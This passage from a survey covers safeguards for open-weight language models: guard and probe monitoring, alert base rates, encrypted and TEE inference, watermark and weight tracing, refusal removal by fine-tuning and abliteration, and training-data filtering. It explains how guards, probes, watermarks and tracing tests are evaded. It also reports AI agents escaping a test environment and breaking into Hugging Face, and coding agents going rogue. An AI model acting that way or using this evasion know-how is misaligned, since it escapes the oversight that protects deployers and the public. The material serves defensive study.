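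5. The tool's reply goes back to the model, ideally after another check, because an email or web page can contain an attacker's instructions.
6. A guard model reads the finished answer before the customer sees it.
7. The software logs the request, the alerts and the tool calls, and sends some alerts to a human reviewer.

A guard sometimes misclassifies text as harmful or harmless, but a permission applies regardless of the text's content. An assistant with no access to the payment system can't issue a refund, however the request is worded. Network limits work the same way. Fogel and colleagues tested a poisoned chat template that made a shopping agent send card details to their server. If the agent could only have contacted the shop's own site, the attack would have failed even if no guard had detected it.

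Some permission decisions need judgement, such as whether a coding agent's next command is dangerous. In *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (2026), language models score each proposed action against 23 written rules, and a score of 0.5 or more on any rule counts as an alarm. If the scoring service fails, that also triggers an approval request, so the action can't go through silently. The tests took 1.43 million calls and cost about $944, less than a tenth of a cent per call.

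### What guard models do

Most guard models are language models fine-tuned to classify text. Meta's Llama Guard uses a fixed list of harmful categories. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard can also label text controversial, which counts as unsafe in its strict mode and safe in its loose mode. The average scores in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) use whichever mode did better on each test. This slightly overstates the model's performance, because a deployer has to choose a mode without knowing the correct labels.

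OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) describes how gpt-oss-safeguard reads a policy written by the deployer and reasons about each text before labelling it. The deployer can change the rules just by editing the policy. OpenAI recommends the model for subtle subjects, for deployers with few labelled examples, and for cases where speed matters less than quality. According to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*, OpenAI admits that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples still do better on complex tasks.

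Three independent tests included versions of all three guards. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 guards on prompts, written reasoning and answers in English and Chinese. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) set each guard to flag 1% of ordinary chat prompts and measured how many of 647 harmful requests the guard caught. *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) tested guards on conversations in ten African languages, based on questions written by experts in six African countries.

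Two of the tests use the F1 score, which combines the share of harmful texts that a guard flags with the share of its flags that are correct. A guard that gets 80% on both has an F1 of 80, and a low value on either lowers the score.

| Guard | F1 on prompts (Wu) | F1 on reasoning (Wu) | F1 on answers (Wu) | Plainly worded harmful requests caught at 1% false alarms (Karne) | F1 in English, then in African languages (Abdullahi) |
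|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 73 | 63 | 66 | 77% | 50, then 38 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8B | 88 | 76 | 84 | 89% | 64, then 42 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20B | 87 | 80 | 81 | not tested | 97, then 78 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 120B | not tested | not tested | not tested | 74% | 95, then 52 |

Written reasoning was the hardest to judge. Across all 18 guards, the average F1 was 76 on prompts, 71 on answers and 66 on reasoning. This matters because a model may work through a harmful request in detail and then refuse it, so a deployer who shows users the reasoning could expose harmful details that the answer leaves out.

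PolyGuard-8B scored highest on prompts, with 91, and YuFeng-XGuard-8B scored highest on reasoning, with 84, and on answers, with 86. YuFeng-XGuard may have had an advantage because several of its developers also worked on S-Eval, the dataset that supplied the harmful prompts. The labels came mainly from a majority vote of three large language models, so they probably contain some mistakes.

### Other languages and false alarms

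Every guard in the table did worse in the African languages. Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard scored low in English partly because the test judged conversations against custom policies, while these two guards have their own fixed categories. The drop is more striking for gpt-oss-safeguard, which is designed to read custom policies. Its drop was smaller when only the conversation was translated and the policy stayed in English, with scores of 85 for the 20B version and 81 for the 120B version. A deployer could therefore try writing the policy in English even if its users write in Hausa or Zulu. Abdullahi and colleagues used Google Translate and removed poor translations, but remaining errors may explain some of the drop.

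Guards sometimes perform better in languages other than English. In Wu and colleagues' test, 17 of the 18 guards scored higher in Chinese than in English on both prompts and answers. Language can also change the type of error. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) found that open models with 17 to 30 billion parameters tended to block too much in other languages, while the guards that blocked too little all had fewer than 10 billion. Tests in English show neither problem, so a deployer should test a guard in the languages its users write.

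Guard models often flag harmless requests that sound harmful. In *Exstill* (2026), gpt-oss-safeguard and two versions of Qwen3Guard flagged between 17.8% and 29.2% of such prompts. The developer of a competing guard ran this test. The prompts were deliberately difficult, so the false-alarm rates on ordinary traffic should be much lower.

### The requests that matter most

Most current models already refuse many harmful requests. Gemma-4-31B, Karne's main test model, complied with only 60 of the 647 requests in their original wording. A guard therefore adds protection mainly by catching requests the model would answer, but every guard in the study was worse at detecting those. Depending on the guard and the wording, the detection rate was 1.1 to 6.4 times as high for refused requests as for answered ones.

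Karne changed the wording of requests while keeping their aim the same, and found that the model and the guards tended to make the same mistakes. Both seem to rely partly on how a request sounds. Shared mistakes weaken the usual argument for using several monitors, that one will catch what another misses. When Karne held the total false-alarm rate at 1%, letting either of two guards raise the alarm never did better than using the best single guard. Fine-tuning Qwen3Guard on varied wordings worked much better, raising its detection rate from 24% to 89% on requests the model would answer.

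Wu and colleagues found another weakness when they tested prompts with disguised meanings. With one type of disguise, PolyGuard-8B's F1 score on the resulting answers fell to 30 and YuFeng-XGuard-8B's fell to 35. A guard with a high average score may therefore still fail against someone who is trying to get past it.

### A cheaper check inside the model

Running a guard takes computing power for every request. A guard as large as the main model could double the computing power needed, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026). Maginative reports that OpenAI has said safety reasoning used up to 16% of total computation in some of its recent launches.

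Activation probes need far less computation because they use activations the main model has already computed. A linear probe like those used on backdoored models can monitor a whole prompt by scoring every token and combining the scores. Developers train it on examples of harmful and harmless prompts.

Averaging the token scores works badly on long prompts. Suppose ten harmful tokens each score 6, all other tokens score zero, and the threshold is 1. In a 20-token prompt, the average is 3 and the probe raises an alarm. In a 1,000-token prompt, the average is 0.06 and the probe misses the harmful tokens. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind got better results on long prompts with probes that use the highest token score or the highest average over a short stretch of text.

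In tests on requests for help with cyberattacks, the best probe was about as accurate as a language model used as a monitor, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Using the probe for clear cases and a language model for the uncertain ones, about 8% of the total, seemed to produce fewer errors than either monitor alone, though the margins of error were wide. Google now uses such probes in Gemini.

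Probes suit open-weight models because the deployer can access the activations, unlike customers of a closed model. A deployer who rents the model through a host's API may not have that access either. A probe works only with the model it was built for, and *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) notes that monitors can become stale when the model changes, so anyone who fine-tunes the model should retest the probe.

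A probe's threshold may not work well on new kinds of prompt. In *The Entanglement Wall* (2026), the main probes, using thresholds chosen on earlier data, blocked most harmless requests on the same topics as harmful ones. Other classifiers in the study blocked fewer of these harmless requests but missed many harmful ones. Probes also have much the same weaknesses as guards. In Karne's study, the probes missed more of the harmful requests that the model would answer than the best guard did. Kramár and colleagues found that their improvements to probes did little against attackers who adapted to the probe.

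### Why most alerts are false

Harmful requests are usually rare, so monitors have the same trouble with false alarms as file scanners. Suppose a service gets a million requests, of which 100 are harmful, and its monitor detects 95% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. It would catch 95 harmful requests and raise 9,999 false alerts, so only about one alert in 106 would be real. At two minutes per alert, checking them all would take one person more than eight weeks of full-time work.

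These rates are also better than those of most guards. PolyGuard-8B, which had the best F1 on prompts in Wu and colleagues' test, missed 9.6% of harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 9.1% of harmless ones. At those rates it would give 90 true alerts and about 91,000 false ones. Its F1 was high because 57% of the test prompts were harmful.

*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) suggests reducing false alerts by checking only important decisions, such as large money transfers, where attacks make up a larger share of cases.

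Running a stricter second check on the alerts can also help. If the second check had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, it would leave about 90 true alerts and 100 false ones. Karne's results suggest that two guards' mistakes won't be independent, so the real improvement would probably be smaller. A deployer could also refuse flagged requests automatically and review only a sample, but it would then refuse thousands of people with harmless requests.

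### Watching users

A deployer who wants to stop abusive users controls every step of the monitoring, so those users can try to get past a guard but can't switch it off.

The deployer can also look at accounts instead of single requests. At a 1% false-alarm rate, an ordinary user who sends ten requests has about one chance in 9,000 of triggering three or more alerts. If the monitor detects 95% of harmful requests, someone who sends ten of them would almost certainly trigger at least three alerts. Reviewing only accounts with several alerts would therefore remove most false alarms. This calculation assumes that false alarms are spread randomly across users, but they aren't, since a security researcher or a crime novelist may trigger the monitor every day. A person should therefore review the conversations before closing an account.

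Account checks need logs, which create a privacy risk. The Fireworks intruders may have obtained stored transcripts from Notion's customers. A deployer can reduce the damage from a break-in by keeping full transcripts only for flagged conversations and deleting them after a set time.

Closing an account may not stop a user of an open-weight model for long, because anyone with the necessary hardware can download the model and run it without the service.

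### Watching the model

A deployer may also need protection from its own model, which could do harm because of a backdoor, a mistake or instructions hidden in a web page. Here too, the deployer wants the monitoring to work, and the model can't remove it as long as the monitor and its settings are out of the model's reach. That separation also needs testing, because the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had first escaped from their test environment.

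*StepShield* (2026) tested monitors on records of coding agents' runs, 8.1% of which showed an agent going rogue. A language model that judged the records caught 95.4% of the rogue runs and wrongly flagged 5.6% of the other runs, so about 60% of its alerts were right. A monitor that looked for fixed patterns caught 86% of the rogue runs but wrongly flagged 78% of the others, which made it useless. A company's own agents presumably go rogue much less often. If one run in a thousand were rogue, only about one in 60 of the language model's alerts would be right.

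Agents also take many steps, and each step can trigger a false alarm. If a probe wrongly flags 5% of steps at random, a harmless task with 20 steps has a 64% chance of at least one alert. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) studied agents that other parties had persuaded to leak information, including one based on the open-weight gpt-oss-20b. When the threshold allowed false alarms in about 5% of whole tasks, the probe caught only about a third of the leaking agents before their first leak.

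Permissions are more dependable than monitoring here, but an agent with fewer permissions can do less work. Monitoring is most useful for actions a deployer has to allow, such as sending email, where a rule can't easily separate good uses from bad ones.

### When the deployer doesn't want a monitor

A deployer who doesn't want a guard model, probes, logs or permission checks can leave them out. The main model will work as before and probably answer faster. This requires no skill in machine learning, whereas removing safeguards from the weights at least means changing the model or finding a copy that someone else has changed.

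Other deployers never set up these controls. Over 293 days, the security companies SentinelOne and Censys found 175,108 publicly reachable servers in 130 countries running Ollama, a program for using open-weight models on one's own machine (SentinelLABS, *Silent Brothers*; The Hacker News, January 2026). Ollama normally accepts requests only from the machine it runs on, but changing one setting opens it to the internet.

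Many of the servers didn't require a password, so strangers could use them for spam or phishing at the owner's expense. Just over 48% advertised that their model and software could call tools. The owners may not have connected any tools, but if they had, a stranger might be able to read the server's files or run commands. At least 201 servers had standard instructions telling the model to ignore safety limits. SentinelLABS could see only some of the instructions, so the true number is probably higher.

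The survey doesn't count how many servers had guard models. Some owners may have put one in their app, but a stranger who sends requests straight to Ollama would bypass it. The total also overstates how many servers were available at any time. The scans detected 36% of them only once, while about 23,000 accounted for most of the activity. That is still a lot of servers with nobody obviously in charge. More than half were on networks such as those of home internet providers, and SentinelLABS couldn't classify the network of nearly one in five.

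Owners who exposed a server by accident can easily fix the problem by restoring the default setting or requiring a login. An owner who wants an unmonitored model can hide it from a survey like this by keeping it off the public internet.

### Screening a prompt that the server can't read

With homomorphic encryption, the server computes on prompts it can't read, so an ordinary guard on that server can't distinguish a request for malware from a request for a recipe. The server can still see who is sending requests, how often and how long they are, and it can limit their number.

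There are ways to check the content anyway, and each gives a different party the power to ignore the result. *HE-Guardrail* runs the check under encryption on the server. The guard produces an encrypted verdict, and the server uses it to choose between the answer and a refusal without learning which one it is sending. In a simplified version, the verdict v is 1 for a harmful request and 0 for a harmless one, and the server computes

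result = v × refusal + (1 − v) × answer

When the verdict v is 0, this gives the answer, and when v is 1, it gives the refusal. v has to be extremely close to 0 or 1. If it were 0.99, the result would still contain 1% of the answer, and a client who knew the standard refusal might subtract it and recover the answer. Schemes such as CKKS compute only approximately, so such a design needs extra steps to push v closer to 0 or 1, and these make an already slow computation slower.

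Because this check runs on the server, users can't remove it, but the server's operator can do so without users being able to tell. The operator also never learns the verdict, so it can't count a user's refusals, close the account or send the request to a reviewer. A user can therefore keep trying after a refusal. If the check wrongly flags a harmless request, the user can't appeal without revealing the prompt.

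The guard could instead run on the user's device, before the device encrypts the prompt. This takes little computation and keeps the prompt private. But a user who controls the device can skip the guard or ignore its warning, and the ciphertext the server receives would look random either way. A guard on the device is still useful when users want it or don't control the device, as with a company laptop that warns staff before they send something dangerous.

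The last option is to run both the guard and the model in a TEE, where the hardware decrypts the prompt but hides it from the host. Only the guard's verdict has to leave the TEE. *KNOX* (2026) describes a system that keeps guards, limits on tools and a sandbox inside processor and GPU TEEs, and records and attests their decisions. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) uses a monitor to check whether an answer leaks sensitive inputs. If it does, another model rewrites the answer, and the hardware signs both steps without revealing the text. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, an OpenAI employee, argues that such methods can make a service both safer and more private.

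The user's device or an outside auditor can use attestation to confirm that the expected guard is running, unless the host has stolen an attestation key. But whoever writes the software still chooses the guard, its threshold and what happens after an alert, so a deployer could correctly attest a guard that almost never raises one.

Few large AI services offered TEE-protected inference in September 2026. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that Google and Amazon rented out machines with TEEs but didn't offer TEE-protected inference through Vertex AI and Bedrock, their main services for using models. Anthropic and OpenAI didn't document offering it. Deployers of open-weight models don't have to wait for these services, because they can rent a machine with a TEE and install the model and guard themselves. The paper suggests that companies could adapt existing systems if a regulator required TEE-protected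 inference within two to three years. Such a rule could work for commercial services, because their customers and auditors can ask for the attestation, but nobody asks a person running a model alone at home for one.

Human review is hard to combine with any of these methods, since a reviewer needs to read the prompt. A TEE could release only flagged prompts. In the earlier example of a million requests, reviewers would see 95 harmful prompts and 9,999 harmless ones whose senders had been promised privacy. A deployer could ask users for permission before releasing a prompt, but a user with something to hide would refuse. The deployer could also release prompts only from accounts with several alerts, which would expose far fewer innocent users. It should tell users about this rule before they type anything.

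## Can copies of a released model be traced?

Runtime monitoring covers only the copies that someone chooses to monitor. The developer of an open-weight model has to rely on publicly visible traces to learn what happened to the rest.

| Trace | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Download counts on a hub | Rough interest in a model | Copies from other sites; one download that a company installs on a thousand servers; inflated or automatic downloads |
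| Declared base models | Which model an uploader started from | Uploaders who leave this out or lie; private copies |
| Text found online | That someone may have used a model | Which model, unless the text contains a detectable pattern |
| Republished weights | That a copy exists, whatever its new name | Every copy that nobody publishes |

A declared base model should be the easiest of these to use, but most models lack one. In *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models*, Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025) found that fewer than 30% of models on Hugging Face had a named parent, the model they were made from. Only 8% had licence details, and more than half had no description. Someone breaking a licence also has a good reason not to name the parent.

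Horwitz and colleagues used existing records to map about 63,000 models, and found that people merge language models about 35 times as often as vision models. The map leaves out undocumented models, which may follow different patterns.

### Watermarks in the text and in the weights

A text watermark is a statistical pattern that readers don't notice but a detector can find. In a common design, a secret key and the preceding words determine which part of the model's vocabulary, say a quarter, is "green" for each new token. The software slightly raises the scores of the green tokens. Ordinary text of 200 tokens would contain about 50 green ones. A text with 90 almost certainly has the watermark, because chance alone would produce that many in fewer than one in a billion texts.

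The program that picks each token adds this watermark without changing the weights. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can therefore turn the watermark off by using a different program.

To prevent that, a developer can put the watermark into the weights. One way is to train a copy of the model to imitate the watermarked output. *OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026) instead edits the model's last matrix, which turns its internal numbers into a score for each possible token. The edit contains several green lists, and the meaning of the text so far determines which list's tokens get higher scores. Paraphrasing keeps most of the meaning, so the watermark is more likely to survive it.

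To check a text, the developer compares how likely each token is under the watermarked model and under the original:

score = average of log(watermarked probability / original probability)

If a token has a 15% chance under the watermarked model and 10% under the original, its score is log(1.5), about 0.41. A high average score across a text suggests that it came from the watermarked model. Bakshi and colleagues report detecting at least 99% of watermarked texts with a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of others. But the normal score varies with the source of the text, so a threshold that works for news articles might wrongly flag more texts of other kinds.

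The developer also has to keep the original last matrix secret, or anyone could put it back. OpenStamp therefore doesn't work for a model whose unmarked weights are already public. Outsiders who want to check a text have to ask the developer.

A developer can also train a model to give an odd answer to a secret prompt, which amounts to a harmless backdoor. An online service that gives the same answer is probably running that model or one derived from it. *Mark Your LLM* (2025) distinguishes proving ownership in this way from detecting generated text. Proving ownership requires only a few prompts that work, while a watermark for detecting text has to appear in answers to as many prompts as possible. A secret prompt doesn't help with a suspicious social-media post, because whoever wrote the post didn't use the prompt.

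### How watermarks survive changes to the model

*Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (2025) tested existing watermarks for open-weight models against common modifications and concluded that none was truly durable. In *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026), Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues trained a watermark into Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and could detect it in about 98% of texts, with a 1% false-alarm rate. They then fine-tuned the model on mathematics or German, without trying to remove the watermark. Detection fell to 15–25% for texts in the fine-tuning domain and 28–40% for other texts.

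Merging combines the weights of several models, often by averaging them. If a watermarked model is averaged equally with an unwatermarked one, a weight that the watermark raised by 0.2 stays raised by only 0.1. Many people could remove a watermark this way without knowing it was there, since Hugging Face has more than 40,000 merged models.

To help watermarks survive merging, Scharff and colleagues simulate it during training. At each step, their software temporarily merges the model being trained with the unmarked model and adjusts the weights so that the merged model also produces watermarked text. With one popular merging method, this raised detection by 25 percentage points on average, and by up to 51, compared with a watermark trained the usual way. However, the tests mostly imitate ordinary reuse, and someone determined to remove the watermark could try other methods.

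The evidence is mixed on whether watermarks survive quantisation. Scharff and colleagues say watermarks may survive mild compression, while Casper and colleagues include quantisation among the changes that can make them undetectable. Survival probably depends on how coarsely the deployer rounds the weights.

Distillation means training a new model on an older one's answers. The new model has its own weights, so a pattern that exists only in the older model's weights is lost. A watermark in the older model's text might carry over, since developers can install watermarks by a similar process, but that would depend on how much watermarked text the new model was trained on.

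Casper and colleagues looked at technical reports for ten of the most downloaded language-model families of 2025 and found no mention of watermarks or other tracing methods. Some developers may use them without saying so.

### Comparing two sets of weights

Models can also be traced without a watermark, because training usually starts from random weights and leaves signs of that starting point. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tests whether two models share a starting point. Its null hypothesis, the assumption the test tries to disprove, is that the models started from independent random weights.

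One test for whether two models are related uses the order of the neurons in each layer, which is arbitrary. If the models are unrelated, the neuron in model B that most resembles the first neuron in model A could be anywhere in its layer. Fine-tuning changes the weights but leaves the neurons in place, so related models tend to have matching neurons in the same positions. The test pairs the most similar neurons from the two models and measures how well their positions agree.

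Suppose a layer had only four neurons and all four pairs were in matching positions. Random pairing would produce this result once in 24 tries on average, so the p-value would be 1/24, or about 0.04. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if the null hypothesis is true, not the probability that the models are unrelated. Real layers have thousands of neurons, so their p-values can be far smaller.

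Zhu and colleagues compared all 210 pairs among 21 models of the same design, and their test identified all 69 related pairs. The usual p-value cut-off of 0.05 would wrongly link about 5% of unrelated pairs, but the related pairs had such small p-values that a much stricter cut-off should still find them. The test recognised a descendant of Llama 2 that had trained on another 750 billion tokens. It also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, came from Llama 2. It did not link two models trained on the same data from different random starting weights.

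Someone can easily evade this test by shuffling the neurons in a layer, along with their connections, which doesn't change any of the model's answers. Zhu and colleagues designed a second test for models whose neurons each have two sets of incoming weights, as Llama's do. It matches one model's neurons to the other's twice, once using each set of weights, and checks whether the two matchings agree. Shuffling changes both matchings in the same way, so it doesn't hide the relationship. The second test also found every related pair of models, and it still worked after the researchers retrained single layers from scratch. Its p-values have no mathematical guarantee, though they behaved as expected on unrelated pairs.

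Neither test is meant to detect distillation. A distilled model starts from its own random weights, so Zhu and colleagues count it as independent.

### Testing a model through its answers

When a company offers a model only through an online service, outsiders can't inspect its weights, but they can compare its outputs with those of other models. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that does this. The researchers send the same random prompts to the suspect model, its possible parent and several unrelated "control" models, then count how often the suspect's first token matches each other model's first token. For each control, the null hypothesis is that the suspect agrees with the possible parent no more often than with that control. The test must reject this hypothesis for every control before it can conclude that the suspect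 derives from the possible parent.

Suppose the suspect agrees with the possible parent on 40% of prompts and with the closest control on 30%. With 100 prompts, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 7% of the time, which is too often to meet a 5% cut-off. With 3,000 prompts, it would almost never appear by chance.

Nikolić and colleagues tested this on more than 600 models with up to 4 billion parameters. With 3,000 prompts, 90% to 95% of the links they reported were correct, and they found 80% to 90% of the derived models. When they started with a particular suspected parent, almost all the reported links were correct.

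A small p-value here means only that two models give unusually similar answers. Two medical models trained on similar textbooks may agree often even if neither is a copy. Using more prompts led to more false links because the test began to pick up such similarities. The results also depend heavily on the choice of controls. With only four randomly chosen controls, 55% of the links were correct on one set of models and fewer than 10% on a more varied set.

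The test also assumes that the suspect's provider hasn't altered the answers to avoid detection. *Stemma* (2026), a newer method that also needs only the suspect's text responses, makes the same assumption.

### Using the order of the training data

A model tends to predict examples from late in its training slightly better than earlier ones. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses this tendency to trace a model's descendants. The developer checks whether the suspect model predicts the later examples in the developer's training data better than the earlier ones. If the developer shuffled that data randomly, an unrelated model's predictions should not follow the training order, even if it was trained on similar data.

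Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 fine-tuned models and got p-values of about one in 100 million or less for all but six. To run the test, the developer needs a record of the order of the training data, and the suspect's service must provide its token probabilities or answer enough queries to estimate them.

Developers can also test whether text came from their model when they can't query the model that wrote it. One method looks for phrases that overlap with the training data and needs several hundred thousand tokens. That might be practical for a busy automated account, but not for one scam email. The other method needs only a few hundred tokens, but the developer has to repeat the last part of training several times with the data in different orders. Repeating even 1% of training could be expensive for a large model.

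### Rebuilding a family tree

Tests on pairs of models don't show which came first. In *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024) reconstruct whole families from weights:

1. They measure how far apart each pair of models' weights are. A model is usually closer to its parent than to its grandparent.
2. They count extreme weights, using a measure called kurtosis. These tend to become more common during general training and rarer during specialised fine-tuning, so a parent usually has more of them than its fine-tuned child.
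3. An algorithm finds the tree that best fits the distances and directions.

For example, suppose models A and B are a distance of 2 apart, B and C are also 2 apart, and A and C are 3 apart. The tree would link A to B and B to C. If A has the most extreme weights, it is probably the original.

This method gives each model only one parent, so it can't represent models merged from several others. Checking every pair among the 3.27 million repositories that Düzgün counted would also take about 5.4 trillion comparisons, though grouping the models by architecture first would rule out most of those comparisons.

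More simply, a hub could compare each new upload with, say, 50 popular originals. In 2025, Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues reported a rate of 100,000 new models a month, which would require 5 million comparisons a month. The UK AI Security Institute thinks the main barrier to using tracing methods is likely to be integrating them into such platforms.

### Proof of training

Proof of training, unlike tracing, shows how a developer made a model. For example, a developer might want to prove that it left a set of dangerous documents out of its training data without revealing the rest of the data. It could publish a hash of the data and then a zero-knowledge proof that training followed the stated steps, which others could check without seeing the data. A signed provenance record can contain the same claim, but readers have to trust whoever signed it.

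A proof of training has to account for every operation in the training run, and producing one usually takes far more computation than the training itself. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for every token, so a model with 8 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens would need about 7 × 10²³ operations. Casper and colleagues call the computation required for such a proof prohibitive for large models.

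Proofs also work best for simple claims, such as whether the training data included a particular document. It's much harder to state mathematically that a developer carried out careful safety training. If someone fine-tunes the model, the original proof doesn't cover the new weights.

### What a match can establish

Tracing is probably most useful in licence disputes. Meta's licence, for example, requires products that use Llama 3 to say "Built with Meta Llama 3". If a start-up claims to have trained its own model, a strong match with Llama's weights would be strong evidence against that claim. The match alone wouldn't prove who copied whom, since both models could come from a third model, but release dates and training records can often settle that.

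Researchers can use the same methods to study which models people build on. If someone finds a backdoor in a popular model, they can also use its family tree to find descendants to check.

A match is less useful for investigating a crime, because it identifies the model but not the person who used it. Suppose investigators link a series of scam messages to gpt-oss-120b. If the scammer used a hosted service, they could ask the companies that offer the model for their logs. If the scammer ran it at home, they would know only that the scammer used a model with millions of downloads a month. The UK AI Security Institute compares tracing to fingerprinting in criminal forensics, but thousands of people may run the same model, and any of them can produce text with a genuine watermark.

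Tracing also begins after someone has used the model, so it can't prevent that use. It may still deter a company that sells a product publicly and could lose a lawsuit, but someone running a private copy at home has much less reason to worry.

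## What stops someone who misuses a model they run themselves?

Signatures, file scans and encrypted prompts don't stop a fraudster who downloads an open-weight model to write convincing messages to bank customers, because these tools protect whoever runs the model, in this case the fraudster.

The fraudster can run the model without a guard model, and tracing works only after the messages have been sent. A model with locked weights isn't an open-weight release. The remaining options are safeguards built into the weights and the decisions a developer makes before release.

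### How people remove refusals

A language model gains most of its knowledge during pretraining on a huge amount of general text. Developers usually train it to refuse harmful requests later, by fine-tuning. Fine-tuning changes how the model responds but leaves most of its knowledge in place, so a model that refuses to explain how to break into a network may still contain the information needed to do it.

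Someone can undo the refusals by fine-tuning the model further on examples in which it complies. A few examples can be enough, because the model doesn't have to learn anything new about the subject. Even harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals by accident, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a guide for developers from the Chinese AI company Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI.

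Abliteration, the other common method, edits the weights directly. Research cited in Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* shows that refusal depends largely on a single direction in a model's activations, meaning a particular pattern across many of its internal numbers. Abliteration uses this finding by changing the weights so that they no longer produce the pattern. The model then rarely refuses but keeps most of its other abilities.

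Neither method takes much time or money. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) wrote that someone could undo even fine-tuning designed to resist tampering in a few minutes, with a few dozen training examples. Casper and colleagues estimated in 2026 that an attack thousands of steps long might still take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

Most people don't need to remove a model's safeguards themselves, because they can download one of the thousands of abliterated models on Hugging Face. The largest models are harder to modify and run, so using them this way takes more skill and computing power. But Tse and colleagues point out that a single professional team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for everyone else.

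Some models hardly need modifying. When UK AISI tested the hacking skills of DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, its testers got past the occasional refusal by repeating the request a few times. British and American government testers found that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 helped with cyberattacks without refusing, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

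### Training a model to resist tampering

Tamper-resistant training is meant to make safeguards harder to remove. In one approach, the developer repeatedly simulates an attacker fine-tuning the model, then adjusts the weights to make the attack less effective. Another approach, circuit breaking, trains the model to produce scrambled activations when it processes harmful text, so that it can't give a helpful answer. Machine unlearning is meant to remove particular knowledge from a model.

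Researchers often measure resistance in steps, in each of which the model processes a small batch of examples and the software adjusts the weights once. Casper and colleagues report that developers of defences often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples, while outside testers find that the best defences withstand only several hundred steps. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because one figure counts examples and the other counts steps. With 16 examples in each step, 300 steps would cover 4,800 examples.

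But many defences fail much sooner than the best ones, often after dozens of fine-tuning steps. Tse and colleagues cite a study that broke leading unlearning methods by fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples, which suggests the methods had hidden the knowledge instead of removing it.

Outside testers also do better because designers tend to prepare for a narrow range of attacks. A tester can change the examples, the size of each adjustment or the whole method, and a defence that withstands one attack may fail against another. Defences that last longer often damage the model's general knowledge and fluency, so developers are less likely to use them.

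A newer idea is to confine certain abilities to separate parts of the model during pretraining, so the developer can leave those parts out of the release. Tse and colleagues say researchers have demonstrated this only at a small scale.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Fine-tuning can't easily give a model knowledge it never had. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by removing text related to biological threats from the training data and then training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch.

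The filter has two stages. The first searches for keywords from a list that a language model compiled from 24,453 documents on risky biology. More than 90% of the training documents contain too few keywords to need another check. The second stage uses a small classifier to select which of the remaining documents to remove. Filtering takes less than 1% of the computation used to train the model.

The main experiments made little use of the second stage, the classifier. For the first 500 billion tokens of training, O'Brien and colleagues removed every document with at least two keywords, about 8% of the total. For the last 50 billion, they used the classifier for one model and only keywords for the other. The keyword filtering must have removed a lot of harmless biology, but both models did about as well as an unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge and reasoning.

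O'Brien and colleagues measured biological knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about facts that are harmless in themselves but related to dangerous work. A model could score 46% on the original questions by always picking the longest answer, compared with 25% for random guessing. They therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version that scores each possible answer separately, so the model can't compare them. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version.

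They then attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them on about 300 million tokens of biology text, for up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with defences added after pretraining. Ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but had no effect on the filtered models' biological knowledge.

The attack took about 17 hours on two high-end graphics cards. If each card rents for $4 an hour, the computing costs $136, which would deter very few people. O'Brien and colleagues think that getting good training data would be a bigger obstacle. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and an attacker would need experts to put together material that is actually dangerous. Nobody knows how much of this material an attack would require.

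Filtering failed when the researchers supplied the missing facts in the prompt. They wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but none of the models resisted an attack that combined fine-tuning with an abstract in the prompt.

How much this weakness matters depends on how much the model helps the user. O'Brien and colleagues argue that someone who can find the right paper could read it without a model. Casper and colleagues reply that experts are better than beginners at finding and using technical information, and the same may be true of models. If so, a model that knows no virology would be a poor research assistant even with a search engine. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

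Filtering also seems to work better for specialised facts than for general behaviour. A model can learn to be abusive from many kinds of text, and filtering out toxic material hasn't reliably made models harder to misuse. Hacking knowledge may also be hard to filter out because attackers and defenders need many of the same skills. The evidence for biology is more encouraging, but it comes from testing small models on quiz questions.

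### Testing the worst case before release

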